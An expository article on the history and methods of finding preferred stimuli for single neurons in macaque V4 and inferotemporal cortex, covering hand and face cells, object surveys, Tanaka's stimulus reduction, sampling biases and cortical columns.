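# How neurophysiologists searched for the preferred stimuli of neurons in primate V4 and inferotemporal cortex

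## The problem of finding what drives a visual neuron

A neuron in a monkey's visual cortex fires faster when the animal sees some images than when it sees others. From the late 1960s to the early 2010s, neurophysiologists working with macaques tried to find out, one neuron at a time, which images raise the firing rate, and above all which image raises it the most. They called that image the optimal or preferred stimulus. As Kreiman points out in the textbook chapter *From the Highest Echelons of Visual Processing to Cognition*, neurons do not want anything, and "preferred" only means that a stimulus triggers more spikes. Early in the visual system, the preferred stimulus was fairly simple, often a bar or an edge at a certain angle. Neurons further along, in area V4 and inferotemporal cortex, respond to shapes, textures and whole objects, and nobody knew in advance which of these to show.

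### From V1 to inferotemporal cortex

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the brain. From there the ventral stream, the chain of areas that a monkey needs for recognising objects, runs forward to inferotemporal cortex (IT) on the lower side of the temporal lobe. Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, gives the order as V1, V2, V4, TEO and TE, where TEO is the posterior part of IT and TE the anterior part. Some fibres skip a stage, for instance from V2 to TEO or from V4 to the back of TE, but the step-by-step connections are more numerous. Most of the stream's output goes from TE to regions that deal with memory, emotion and decisions. Kreiman (2018), in *First steps into inferior temporal cortex*, calls IT the last purely visual stage, because the visually responsive areas beyond it also receive input from other senses.

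Each visual neuron has a receptive field, the part of the visual field where a stimulus can change its firing. Receptive fields get larger along the ventral visual stream. In posterior IT they span about 1.5 to 4 degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees), which is more than in V4. Estimates for anterior IT range from about 2 degrees to several tens of degrees. A neuron with a receptive field this large could in principle be sensitive to almost any arrangement of contours and colours within it.

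Neurophysiologists looked in IT because of studies of brain damage. In 1938 Klüver and Bucy removed the temporal lobes of monkeys and found that the animals no longer recognised objects. The monkeys also became docile and sexually indiscriminate, and would eat inedible objects such as bolts. Gross, in his autobiographical chapter *Charles G. Gross*, recounts how Chow, Mishkin and Pribram then showed that lesions of IT alone produced the visual impairment, while lesions of the amygdala produced the other symptoms.

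In *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972) reviewed evidence that monkeys are very poor at learning to tell two visual patterns apart after losing inferotemporal (IT) cortex on both sides, but discriminate sounds, textures, tastes and smells as well as before. These monkeys have no blind areas. Their acuity is normal, and so are their threshold for detecting a brief flash and the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady to them. Large partial lesions of V1 have nearly the opposite effect. They leave blind areas and change visual thresholds but have little effect on visual learning.

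So IT matters for more than detecting light and detail. It is harder to tell from lesions whether it serves perception or memory, since a monkey can fail a learning task either because it does not see the difference between two patterns or because it does not remember it. Gross and his colleague Alan Cowey thought that damage to TE mainly affected visual memory and that damage further back impaired perception, an idea Gross later called only a preliminary step. More recently, Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025), in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, describe the area as critical for both. Lesions show only where a function depends on the tissue. Kreiman argues that learning which features the cells there extract from an image requires recording from single cells at millisecond resolution.

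### One electrode beside one cell

The basic instrument is a microelectrode, a fine metal wire insulated except at its tip. The experimenter lowers it into the cortex until it picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. Several cells may lie within range, so Gross and colleagues studied only signals whose spikes kept a constant size and waveform, which they took as a sign that the spikes came from a single neuron. An amplifier fed the spikes to a loudspeaker, so the experimenters could hear a cell fire faster while they moved something across the screen.

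The same picture does not produce the same number of spikes each time, so a single presentation reveals little. Kreiman shows recordings from three IT sites during ten repetitions each of five pictures, and the pattern of spikes differs visibly from one repetition to the next. The firing rate also takes about 100 milliseconds to rise after a picture appears, because the signal must first pass through the earlier visual stages. Experimenters therefore usually count spikes within a fixed window and average over repetitions. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, counted from 70 to 200 milliseconds after each image appeared and subtracted the background rate. The subtraction matters because IT neurons can fire without a stimulus. Nearly all those that Gross and colleagues recorded did so, at between 1 and 30 spikes a second.

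Averaging does not remove every source of error, because a cell may respond weakly to a good stimulus if it was stimulated too recently or if the state of the brain has changed. Most of the cells that Gross and colleagues studied responded less and less when stimuli came less than 5 seconds apart, and some, more often in TE, needed more than 15 seconds to recover. Their monkeys were under anaesthesia, and whenever the electrical activity at the scalp became slow and regular, cells that had been firing vigorously gave little or no response to the same stimulus. So the experimenters began rousing the animals with sounds, touches and smells between presentations.

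### The search written as a maximisation

DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, put the whole enterprise into a short formula. Describe each stimulus by a list of numbers x, which might be the brightness of every pixel or, more economically, the length, width and angle of a bar. The response function f(x) gives the neuron's average firing rate for the stimulus x. Let X be the set of stimuli that the experimenter is able and willing to show. The preferred stimulus is then

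x* = argmax f(x), over all x in X,

where "argmax" means the stimulus at which f is highest, as opposed to the height itself. Writing f as a function of x alone assumes that fatigue and brain state stay constant, which the observations above show to be a real assumption. The formula also makes plain that x* depends on X as much as on the neuron. A cell that never meets a face in the experiment cannot have a face as its preferred stimulus.

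We naturally picture f as a hill with x* at the top. DiMattina and Zhang also describe two other shapes, and simple formulas are enough to tell the three apart. Suppose a stimulus has two adjustable dimensions, a and b, measured from a reference stimulus at a = b = 0, to which the cell fires at 50 spikes a second.

- **Peak:** f = 50 − a² − b². Any change in either dimension lowers the rate. The reference stimulus is the preferred one, and there is no other.
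- **Ridge:** f = 50 − a². The cell is sensitive to a and indifferent to b. Every stimulus with a = 0 gives 50 spikes a second, so a whole line of stimuli ties for the best, and an experimenter who reports one of them has picked it arbitrarily.
- **Saddle:** f = 50 − a² + b². Changes in a lower the rate and changes in b raise it. Someone who varies only a will take the reference stimulus for a peak, although along b it is the worst choice available. If b can range from −3 to 3, the highest rate is 59, at both ends of that range.

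Only the peak has a single preferred stimulus. On the ridge, the direction along which the response stays constant is more informative, because it shows which changes in the stimulus don't affect the cell. The saddle has two preferred stimuli, with a non-preferred one between them, and the limits of the experiment determine where those two lie.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such edge cases. DiMattina and Zhang consider a small network in which two receptors feed two intermediate neurons, which in turn feed the neuron under study. Each neuron's output rises whenever its total input rises. W is the table of connection strengths from the receptors to the intermediate neurons, and v lists the strengths of the connections from those neurons to the neuron under study. The slope of f with respect to the two receptor inputs is then a positive number times Wᵀd, where Wᵀ is W with its rows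 and columns exchanged and d contains the entries of v, each multiplied by a positive slope. This product cannot be zero if v is not zero and W is non-degenerate (neither row is a multiple of the other). Some small change to any stimulus would therefore raise the firing rate, so the rate can peak only at the edge of X.

The same argument covers deeper networks as long as no layer leading to the neuron has more units than the one before it. The result fits the common observation that many sensory neurons fire more as contrast goes up, so that the "best" contrast is the highest one the equipment can produce. It holds only when the dimensions of x are the raw inputs to the network, such as pixel brightness. A neuron's response can still peak in the middle of a dimension that an experimenter defines, such as the angle of a bar.

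Even when x* is a true peak, it does not give the cell's selectivity, which is the range of stimuli around x* to which the cell responds. For example, a cell with f = 50 − a² − b² and a cell with f = 50 − 10a² − 10b² have the same preferred stimulus and maximal rate, but the second responds to a far narrower range. This omission is serious for IT, where responses are graded. Kreiman stresses that IT cells do not simply fire for one kind of object and stay at baseline for everything else.

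### The recording-time budget

An experimenter cannot find a neuron's preferred stimulus by testing every possible image, because there are too many. A grid of 100 by 100 squares, each either black or white, allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, or about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰. For greyscale images of the same size, Ponce and colleagues give a figure of roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸², and they note that using only natural images shrinks the problem without making it feasible. Even a grid of 5 by 5 squares allows 33,554,432 black-and-white patterns, and showing each one for a second would take 388 days.

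Describing stimuli by a few chosen dimensions reduces the number needed, but that number rises quickly as dimensions are added. With ten values per dimension, three dimensions need 1,000 stimuli and six need a million. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Tanaka writes that the underlying difficulty for IT is that the natural world has a great variety of object features, and nobody knows how the brain reduces this variety to fewer dimensions.

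An experimenter can record from a cell for only a limited time. Showing 500 stimuli five times each, at one second per presentation, takes about 42 minutes without breaks. That is roughly the timing used in evolutionary searches around 2010. If the cell needs 5 seconds between presentations, as many did in the early recordings, the same set takes almost three and a half hours. Recording sessions with awake monkeys rarely last that long. Those of Ponce and colleagues lasted between one and three hours, depending on how long the animal was willing to keep its eyes on a fixation point. Recordings from anaesthetised animals can last longer, and Gross and colleagues once spent 12 hours on one neuron. Even 12 hours, at one second per presentation and five repetitions, would be enough for only 8,640 images.

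In a fixed recording time, repeating each stimulus more often means testing fewer stimuli. If a cell's spike count has a standard deviation of 3 across repetitions, the average of five repetitions is uncertain by about 3/√5, or 1.3 spikes. Showing each stimulus only once lets the experimenter test five times as many, but then a difference of two or three spikes between two stimuli means very little.

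### Search bias and stopping rules

An experimenter can test only a small part of X, so the result depends partly on which part is tested. Search bias is any effect that the choice of stimuli, of moves from one stimulus to the next, or of neurons has on the result independently of the response function. Kreiman states the simplest case, that "we can only find tuning for those stimuli that we probe." Gross and colleagues encountered a less obvious case when they compared TE with the cortex just behind it. More cells in TE responded to unusual shapes, but the cells further back were easier to drive with ordinary bars of light, so the experimenters had less reason to try unusual shapes on them. They conceded that this alone might explain the difference, and they called their set of frequently used stimuli "impoverished".

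A stopping rule is the condition under which an experimenter ends a search and reports its result. It can distort a finding even when the stimuli are well chosen. An experimenter can call a cell visually responsive after one effective stimulus, but can call it unresponsive only after many stimuli have failed. Gross and colleagues sometimes left or lost a cell before they had tested enough stimuli to call it unresponsive, and they excluded such cells from the sample. They warned that this probably inflated their share of visually responsive cells, which was more than four-fifths.

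Over the following decades, neurophysiologists developed four main ways to choose the limited number of stimuli they could show a neuron. In the first surveys, they held up whatever objects were within reach and listened for a response. Tanaka's group started with an object that worked and simplified it step by step to the smallest combination of features that still drove the cell at its maximum. Others replaced real objects with parametric sets of shapes, varying them along a few chosen dimensions and showing the combinations systematically. In an evolutionary search, the fourth method, a computer makes each new batch of shapes by altering and recombining those that drove the cell best in the previous batch.

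## First surveys with hand-held objects

When Charles Gross first looked for stimuli that would drive inferotemporal cells, he found almost none. In the mid-1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he and Peter Schiller showed anaesthetised monkeys diffuse light, which physiologists already knew to be a weak stimulus for cortical cells. By averaging across 100 or more presentations, they detected a response in about a quarter of the cells. They also tried circles, edges and bars of light on about 30 cells and got no response. Gross recalls that they did not know why. Inferotemporal cortex might be organised differently from the cat visual cortex, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells tuned to bars and edges. Gross and Schiller might also have shown the wrong stimuli, the anaesthetic might have silenced the cells, or the monkeys' eyes might have been out of focus.

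They next recorded from awake monkeys facing a board with small windows, in which an experimenter would show an eye, a wiggling finger, a burning cotton bud or a bottle brush. Most cells now fired vigorously until the animal got bored. But an awake monkey turns its eyes to whatever interests it, so the experimenters could not tell whether the cells were involved in attention or simply had receptive fields at the centre of gaze. To test the second idea, Gross returned to immobilised animals, this time at Harvard with Carlos Eduardo Rocha-Miranda and David Bender.

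### Slits, cutouts and a waved hand

Gross and colleagues tested 17 macaques with a translucent screen 70 centimetres square, 57 centimetres from the eyes. From behind the screen they projected slits of light, usually one degree wide, or moved cardboard cutouts by hand, which the monkey saw as dark shapes. To map a receptive field, the experimenter swept a slit across the screen, listened to the cell's firing over a loudspeaker and marked where it started and stopped. As a check, a prism mounted on an electrically driven coil swept the slit automatically while a computer added up the spikes, usually over ten sweeps in each direction. The two methods gave similar fields. The check was possible only for cells that responded to the standard light stimuli, so the experimenters worked by ear alone with cells that needed a dark or unusual shape.

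The experimenters studied 263 neurons, 205 in TE and 58 in or near the area just behind it. The median receptive field in TE covered 409 square degrees, about the size of a square 20 degrees on a side, compared with 69 square degrees for the cells further back. The largest fields were probably larger than measured, because the experimenters treated the edge of the screen as the edge of the field. Every field included or touched the fovea, the spot on the retina that corresponds to the centre of gaze.

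The experimenters introduced dark shapes, colours and complex patterns only after several experiments, so they did not test the first cells with them. They had not planned to test colour until one cell responded to none of the standard stimuli but responded strongly to some coloured slides. After that, they often tried red, green and blue light when a cell was hard to drive. In 19 of the 52 cells they compared across colours, brightness could not explain the response. They declined to estimate how common colour preferences were, because they had mostly tested colours only after white light had failed to drive a cell. They also stopped using checkerboards, which drove several cells well, because the edges of a receptive field were hard to locate with them.

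When no light stimulus would drive one TE cell, Gross and colleagues waved a hand at the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts to find out which features of the hand mattered. They ranked the shapes by the strength of the response but found no simple physical dimension that explained the order. The order did match how closely they thought each shape resembled the shadow of a monkey's hand. Fingers pointing up or sideways worked, while fingers pointing down had very little effect. They noted that a monkey usually sees its own hand in the first two positions. Three cells in total preferred hand-like shadows. The group's first report was published in 1969. Its draft did not mention the hand cell, and Gross added it because Hans-Lukas Teuber, his former head of department at MIT, urged him to.

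In his autobiography, Gross explains why they noticed the response to a hand and went on to try brushes, feathers and pieces of fur. He had been a guest of the Polish scientist Jerzy Konorski, who had predicted that IT would contain "gnostic" neurons selective for faces, body parts or simple objects. Teuber liked to tell stories about patients who could no longer recognise faces after damage to the temporal lobe. Down the hall at MIT, Jerry Lettvin was studying cells in the frog that seemed to detect bugs. The experimenters therefore had reasons to expect a cell for hands or faces before they found one, and these expectations influenced which objects they picked up.

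The hand cell also changed how Gross and colleagues interpreted the rest of their data. Of the 128 neurons that responded to dark stimuli, about 50 responded best to a rectangle, and for the others the best stimulus they found was a more complex shape. Many cells' responses seemed to depend little on length, width or orientation. The researchers suggested that such a cell might look unselective only because they had never found the complex feature it was selective for.

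### Over a thousand junk objects

Gross writes that for 12 years nobody tried in print to replicate or refute these findings. He partly blames his group's sparse use of quantitative methods and mechanical stimulus presentation. Their published picture of a toilet brush, often a good stimulus for IT cells, may also have contributed. But Edmund Rolls's group at Oxford had come across similar cells in the 1970s while investigating whether IT cells signal the reward value of what a monkey sees. Rolls, Judge and Sanghera (1977) wrote that in the earlier recordings bars or edges could be effective, but much more complex stimuli sometimes seemed necessary. Rolls recalls in *Face Neurons* that his group had by then seen responses to faces but wanted more evidence before describing face-selective neurons, because Hubel and Wiesel's work on bars and edges dominated the field. A short notice of such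 cells followed in 1979.

The fuller study was *Visual Neurones Responsive to Faces in the Monkey Temporal Cortex* (Perrett, Rolls and Caan, 1982). The experimenters recorded 497 neurons in three awake monkeys, at the bottom of the superior temporal sulcus, a deep groove that borders IT and receives input from it. The monkeys had learned to lick for fruit juice when they saw one stimulus and not to lick when they saw another, because licking then brought salt water. The experimenters mixed faces and objects among these trials, so the monkeys kept looking. After a warning tone, a shutter opened for one second, and electrodes near the eyes confirmed that the monkey was fixating. These methods solved much of the problem Gross had had with his board of windows.

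They also collected over 1,000 three-dimensional objects, which they called junk objects. The objects differed in size, shape, colour, surface pattern and texture, so that a cell's responses to several of them could reveal which of these properties affected the cell. All were under 20 centimetres long for ease of storage. Showing every object to every cell would have been impractical. Presenting each of 1,000 objects four times, with half a second for the tone and one second for the object, would take 100 minutes even if swapping objects took no time, and Perrett and colleagues describe testing periods that often lasted more than an hour but never more than three.

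At least 48 neurons responded two to ten times as strongly to faces as to anything else. The experimenters tested 38 of these with junk objects, often many of them. Three responded weakly to objects in general, and 12 weakly or inconsistently to particular objects. Perrett and colleagues concede that such tests give only a limited indication of selectivity. They defend the method by pointing out that the same objects had revealed preferences for particular visual features in other cells nearby.

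Arousal probably did not cause the cells' responses to faces. Loud noises, touches on the leg and an air puffer aroused the monkeys more than faces did, as measured by the sweat response of the skin, but had little effect on the cells. In addition, some cells responded to the eyes alone, others to the mouth or the hair, and some only to the whole face. If arousal had caused these responses, all the cells should have responded most to whichever part was most arousing.

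### Fourteen objects and 151 cells

In *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, Desimone and colleagues (1984), including Albright and Gross, used a fixed procedure instead of improvising. They recorded from the central part of TE in anaesthetised monkeys and tested every cell with slits, edges and bars of different lengths and widths, in at least four orientations and in four colours as well as black and white. Then they showed each cell the same 14 objects by hand, several times each. These were plastic models of a human head, a human hand, an apple, a banana, a flower, a snake and a spider, a furry monkey doll, and six brushes in different colours. They chose some objects because monkeys want them, find them interesting or fear them, and the brushes because brushes had produced strong responses in their earlier studies.

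If a cell seemed to respond more to some stimuli than to others, the experimenters tested it further. Motorised arms moved the stimuli past the animal in random order, presenting each one at least five times in each of two directions. The experimenters added photographs of the effective object at half, full and double size, photographs cut into 4 to 10 pieces and rearranged, and plain cutouts with the object's outline. They compared responses only within a block of interleaved trials, because the responsiveness of IT cells drifts over time.

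In the survey, Desimone and colleagues sorted 151 cells as follows.

| Result | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| No response to any stimulus | 20 |
| Responses too weak or inconsistent to study | 21 |
| Responsive, with no clear selectivity | 44 |
| Selective for shape, colour, texture or a combination of these | 33 |
| Selective, but for features the experimenters could not identify | 28 |
| Selective for faces | 3 |
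| Selective for hands | 2 |

Of the 110 cells that responded well enough to study, 66 were selective. Sixty-one per cent of the selective cells responded at least weakly to every stimulus, so most were far from being detectors for a single object. Still, 73 per cent responded more strongly to at least one complex object than to the slits and bars. Fourteen of the shape-selective cells did not respond to slits or bars at all, and Desimone and colleagues say they would have classified these cells as unresponsive if they had not tested them with the objects.

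When the experimenters presented objects by hand, one cell responded to the hand and the brush but not to the apple. In the second stage, they used cutouts and found that the cell responded to irregular edges in general. A jagged shape that looked nothing like a hand worked about as well as the brush, and rectangles produced no response. Without the cutouts, the experimenters might have called it a hand cell.

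The two cells they did label hand-selective behaved differently. One of them responded to the front and back of the model hand, to photographs of human and monkey hands from 2.5 to 10 degrees wide, and to a white cutout of a hand in any orientation. It did not respond to cutouts with a row of parallel bars in place of fingers, although the bars were spaced similarly. It also stopped responding to a monkey-hand cutout when the experimenters filled in the gaps between the fingers. It responded only weakly to a scrambled photograph of the hand, which kept its colour and much of its internal detail.

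The three face-selective cells in the survey lay far apart, so to find more, the experimenters moved to a small zone deep in the superior temporal sulcus where other studies had reported such cells. There, 17 of 50 cells responded strongly to the model head and weakly or not at all to anything else. The other 33 did not respond well to any stimulus. Face cells made up 2 per cent of the cells in the survey and 34 per cent in the chosen zone, so neither figure describes IT as a whole.

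### What the starting set decides

Everything later in such a search depends on the starting set, the stimuli shown first. In the 1984 survey, this set partly reflected earlier successes. Six of the 14 objects were brushes, which had worked in earlier experiments where the experimenters tried whatever was at hand. The brushes differed in colour but much less in shape, so the set contained only nine kinds of object. Including brushes again made the survey more likely to find cells that respond to bristles or jagged outlines, but no more likely to find cells that respond to shapes nobody had thought to show.

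A simple calculation shows which cells a small set tends to miss. Suppose a cell responds to a fraction p of all kinds of objects, and an experimenter draws n objects at random. The chance that none of them drives the cell is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An experimenter who tests 14 objects has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of missing a cell that responds to half of all objects. The chance is 23 per cent for a cell that responds to one object in ten, and 87 per cent for one in a hundred. With 1,000 objects, the experimenter would almost never miss the one-in-a-hundred cell, but would still miss a one-in-a-thousand cell 37 per cent of the time. These figures assume random draws, whereas real sets may include six similar brushes, which count for less than six different objects. The slits and bars also gave cells additional chances to respond. Still, the most selective cells are the most likely to end up among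 the unresponsive ones, so the cells that remain for study are more broadly tuned than the population as a whole.

This complicates one of the main conclusions of Desimone and colleagues, that most IT neurons are not narrowly tuned. They acknowledged that some of their poorly responsive and apparently unselective cells might have preferred something they never showed. Anaesthesia could also have explained the poor responses, but a study of awake monkeys had found a similar proportion of poorly responsive cells. The 41 cells they set aside make up 27 per cent of the sample of 151. They identified 44 per cent of the sample as selective, but if all 41 were highly selective, the figure would be 71 per cent, and the true proportion could lie anywhere in that range.

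The reported share of responsive cells can also be too high. Gross and colleagues reported 82 per cent in TE and 86 per cent further back, but they left out some cells that they lost too early to call unresponsive. Leaving these out raises the figure, while cells whose stimulus was missing from the set lower it. They did not report how many cells they omitted, so a reader cannot correct for either error. Desimone and colleagues kept their 41 failures in the total, which at least allows the calculation above.

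An experimenter who finds that a cell responds to a hand calls it a hand cell, and then judges other shapes by how much they look like a hand. For the 1972 cell, that was the only ordering that fitted the responses. Desimone and colleagues addressed this problem by listing what their hand cells needed for the strongest response, which was roughly four long curved spokes and a short one on a central core, in skin colour and with a fine texture. They remarked that such a list comes close to describing a hand, but allowed that someone might still find a simpler feature. The problem was real for one of the face-selective cells of Perrett and colleagues. Most of its response to a line drawing of a face came from the eyes, drawn as two circles with dots inside, and the response vanished when the experimenters showed only the circles or only the dots. "Face cell" fairly summarises what drove that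 neuron in the laboratory, but doesn't identify which part of the drawing mattered.

Responses are also more graded than the name suggests. Rolls reports that a face cell typically fires strongly to a few faces and progressively less to others, in an order that differs from cell to cell. Gross says that nobody has seen an IT cell that responds only to one person's face and does so across different views.

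The best reply to these criticisms is the controls, which are strong for faces. Rearranging the parts of a face keeps most of its lines, colours and textures, yet it nearly abolished the responses that Desimone and colleagues recorded. In Perrett and colleagues' study, three of the four cells tested with cut-out photographs of facial features responded more to the correct arrangement than to jumbled ones. The snake and spider models frightened monkeys in their home cages but did not drive the face or hand cells, which is evidence against general arousal as the explanation. Interleaved trials ruled out the possibility that a cell had merely become less responsive between stimuli. The cells also tolerated changes in size, position and orientation, and it is hard to think of a single colour patch or edge that could account for their responses across all these changes.

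But the experimenters tested a cell with cutouts and scrambled photographs only if it had responded to one of the 14 objects. During the first round of testing by hand, they estimated the strength of each response themselves, without a random order to guard against bias. Because the controls were variations on the most effective object, they could show which parts of a hand a cell needed in order to respond, but were unlikely to reveal an unrelated shape that evoked a stronger response.

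Even when a cell reached the second stage, the controls did not always show what it was responding to. Twenty-eight of the 66 selective cells responded to several objects with no obvious feature or meaning in common, such as a brush and a hand. These cells did not respond to the simple shapes, colours and textures that Desimone and colleagues tried. The researchers had the impression that the cells were selective for features of some kind, but they had no systematic way to simplify a brush until only the effective part remained. Tanaka's group later did this with images on a computer.

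## Reducing an object to the feature that drives the cell

Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues at RIKEN, a research institute outside Tokyo, turned the paper-cutout tests of Desimone and colleagues into a systematic procedure. They used it to find what they called a cell's critical feature, the smallest combination of features that still evoked the maximal response.

### From a model animal to a critical feature

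The monkeys were under anaesthesia. For each cell, Tanaka describes the following steps:

1. Isolate the spikes of a single cell.
2. Show the monkey many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, presenting different sides of each one in different orientations.
3. Film the effective models with a video camera, show the pictures on a television monitor, and pick the picture that evokes the strongest response.
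4. Simplify this picture step by step while recording from the cell.
5. When no further simplification leaves the response intact, take what remains as the critical feature.
6. Modify the critical feature to find out which of its properties matter.

Experimenters simplify an object by, for example, removing its colour or texture, or replacing a complicated outline with a plain geometric shape (Knoblich and Riesenhuber, 2002, *Stimulus Simplification and Object Representation*).

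One cell responded most strongly to a picture of a water bottle, which the experimenters reduced to a vertical ellipse with a downward projection. They showed each version ten times and divided the average response by the response to the bottle.

Many objects besides bottles contain something like an ellipse with a projection. In *Coding visual images of objects in the inferotemporal cortex*, Tanaka, Saito and colleagues (1991) described critical features in general as partial features shared by several different natural objects. This may explain why 28 cells in the 1984 survey responded to several objects with nothing obvious in common. If a brush and a hand both contain the feature that drives a cell, the cell will respond to both, even though a person would not put them in the same category.

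Another cell responded best to a model of a pear. The cell's critical feature was a rounded body with a smaller rounded head sticking out towards 10 o'clock, joined to it by a smooth, concave neck. The experimenters then altered this shape in several ways.

| Change to the critical feature | Effect on the response |
| --- | --- |
| Head alone, or body alone | No response |
| Square head instead of a rounded one | Response disappeared |
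| Body cut in half | Fell by 51 per cent |
| Neck with sharp corners, or straight neck | Fell by 78 or 85 per cent |
| Upper right contour alone, or lower left contour alone | No response |
| Projection of a different width or length | Little effect |

The top row shows that the cell did not simply add up its responses to the parts. Neither the head nor the body evoked a response alone, so a cell that summed those responses would not have responded to the two together. More surprisingly, straightening the neck reduced the response more than removing half the body did, even though the neck takes up little of the picture and most people would not list it among the parts of a pear. Tanaka presents this cell as one of those for which his group most clearly determined the range of effective shapes, so the results for a typical cell were less clear.

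The group also used critical features to measure which changes a cell tolerates. Reversing light and dark cut the response by more than half in 60 per cent of the cells they tested, and replacing the solid shape with a line drawing of its contour did so in 70 per cent. Rotating the feature by 90 degrees also cut the response by more than half in most cells. Moving it around the receptive field mattered less, since the cells mostly kept their preference for one shape over another wherever the shapes appeared. Tolerance for size varied widely. About a fifth of the cells responded over a size range of more than four octaves (sixteenfold), while 43 per cent responded over less than two octaves (fourfold).

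### Moderately complex features

After determining the critical features of hundreds of cells, Tanaka concluded that most cells in TE need "moderately complex" features. These are more complex than the orientation, size, colour or simple texture that drives cells in V1, but simpler than a whole object. Some are shapes, and others combine a shape with a colour or a texture. Further back, in the rear third or quarter of IT, however, Tanaka and colleagues could drive most cells to their maximum with a bar or a disk of the right size, orientation or colour.

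If each TE cell signals only a partial feature, no single cell can identify an object. Tanaka and colleagues therefore proposed that a combination of active cells represents each object, with each cell signalling one feature of the object.

Faces were an exception. In one electrode track, the group found five cells that responded selectively to faces. For one cell, they could simplify the face to the eyes and nose. For the other four, they found nothing simpler than a face that worked as well. The reduction cannot show whether those cells need nearly everything in a face or the experimenters never tried the right simplification.

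Kobatake and Tanaka (1994), in *Neuronal Selectivities to Complex Object Features in the Ventral Visual Pathway*, used the method to find out where along the ventral stream such selectivity arises. They recorded in V2, V4, TEO and TE. For each cell they first determined the critical feature by reduction. They then showed the same cell a fixed set of 32 simple stimuli. Sixteen were bars, in four orientations and two lengths, either lighter or darker than the background. The other sixteen were squares in four colours and two sizes, again lighter or darker. From these responses they calculated a ratio:

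r = (strongest response to any of the 32 simple stimuli) / (strongest response to any stimulus).

A cell with r near 1 responds as well to a bar or a coloured square as to anything else, while a cell with r near 0 hardly responds to simple stimuli. Kobatake and Tanaka called cells with r above 0.75 "primary", those between 0.25 and 0.75 "immature elaborate", and those below 0.25 "mature elaborate".

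In TE, most cells responded negligibly or not at all to the simple stimuli. V4 and TEO contained all three groups, and a single electrode track could pass through both cells that needed a complex feature and cells that responded maximally to a simple one. In V2, the experimenters found no clear evidence of selectivity for complex features. They inferred that local networks in V4 and TEO build the selectivity. A network that combines simple features into complex ones would have cells near its input that respond to simple features, cells near its output that need complex ones, and others in between. An electrode that samples these cells at random should therefore find the mixture that the experimenters found in V4 and TEO.

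The inference is reasonable, but the groups were named as if it were true. A cell with r = 0.5 might be a halfway stage in building a more selective cell, or it might be useful in its own right. Tanaka also says that the borders between the groups are arbitrary. A cell that fires 50 spikes a second to its critical feature would be "mature" if it fired 12 to the best bar and "immature" if it fired 13. Moving the borders would change the size of each group but probably not remove the contrast between TE and V4, because most TE cells responded so little to the simple stimuli.

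The ratio is also biased in a less obvious way. Its denominator comes from a search tailored to each cell, while its numerator comes from 32 fixed stimuli. A V2 cell selective only for the orientation and width of a bar might respond more strongly to a width missing from the set. Tanaka reports that such cells in V2 and V4 responded well, but not maximally, to the set. The ratio therefore makes cells look somewhat more selective for complex features than they are. Because this bias affected all four areas, it weakens the figures for any one area more than it weakens the comparison between them.

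### Neighbouring cells and the 1,300 modules

In V1, cells that lie above and below one another prefer the same orientation, and neurophysiologists call such a group a column. Fujita, Tanaka and two colleagues looked for something similar in TE in a 1992 study, which Tanaka summarises. They recorded from two cells at once with a single electrode and determined the critical feature of one of them. In most cases, the other cell also responded to this feature and to its less effective variants, but the two cells' best stimuli differed slightly, or their responses fell off in different ways as the stimulus became less like the best one.

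They then measured how far this similarity extended. They determined the critical feature of a cell in the middle of a long electrode track, then tested all the other cells along the track with a fixed set of stimuli that included the feature itself, rotated versions of it and some control stimuli that had not driven the first cell. When the track ran perpendicular to the cortical surface, cells through nearly the whole thickness of the cortex responded to the feature or to something related. When the track ran at an angle, only cells near the first one did, in a stretch that averaged 400 micrometres wide. Cells beyond it responded to nothing in the set, or only to the control stimuli.

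The real width is probably slightly more than 400 micrometres, because a slanting track may cross only the edge of a column. If the columns are circular and a track crosses them at a random distance from the centre, the average length of track inside a column is π/4 of the diameter, so 400 micrometres would imply a diameter of about 510. Tanaka divided the surface of the part of TE he studied into squares of 500 by 500 micrometres and arrived at 1,300 modules, which implies an area of 325 square millimetres. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed width, since the same area would hold about 2,000 squares of 400 by 400 micrometres.

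The group checked the columns with optical imaging, which does not rely on sampling one cell at a time. Active tissue takes oxygen out of the blood, and blood with less oxygen absorbs more light at a certain red wavelength, so active patches of exposed cortex look slightly darker under a red lamp. In earlier sessions, the experimenters had determined the critical features of 15 to 25 cells in the same piece of cortex. They now showed these features to the monkey while a camera filmed the surface. Each feature produced one to seven dark spots in a window of 3.3 by 6.1 millimetres. The spots averaged 490 micrometres across, and one always covered the place where the electrode had found the corresponding cell.

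These results confirm the clustering, but they also make the figure of 1,300 harder to interpret. A window of that size holds about 80 modules of 500 by 500 micrometres, so a single feature could activate nearly a tenth of them. The number of modules is therefore not the number of features that TE can represent. The spots also overlapped. Three critical features from one electrode track, all involving a change in brightness, produced spots that shared the site of the track but extended from it in different directions. Together the spots covered 1,100 micrometres. Tanaka therefore redrew neighbouring columns as overlapping, with related features changing gradually across the surface.

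### When the order of the cuts decides the answer

In computing terms, reduction is a greedy search. At each step the experimenter accepts a change that does not weaken the cell's response, and does not reconsider it. This is much faster than testing every combination of parts. A picture with ten removable parts has 1,024 possible combinations, and showing each of them ten times for one second would take almost three hours. An experimenter who tries deleting each remaining part in turn, accepts one harmless deletion and starts again needs at most 10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 tests, or about nine minutes at the same rate.

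Real reductions take longer, because the experimenters also adjust shapes and decide what to try next. Tanaka's own group once skipped the method to save time. They had trained two monkeys for a year to tell 28 shapes apart and wanted to know whether this had changed TE. They compared each cell's responses to the training shapes with its response to the best of the usual animal and plant models. About 25 per cent of cells responded most strongly to a training shape, compared with 5 per cent in untrained monkeys. So a cell's critical feature may also depend on the monkey's visual experience over the past year.

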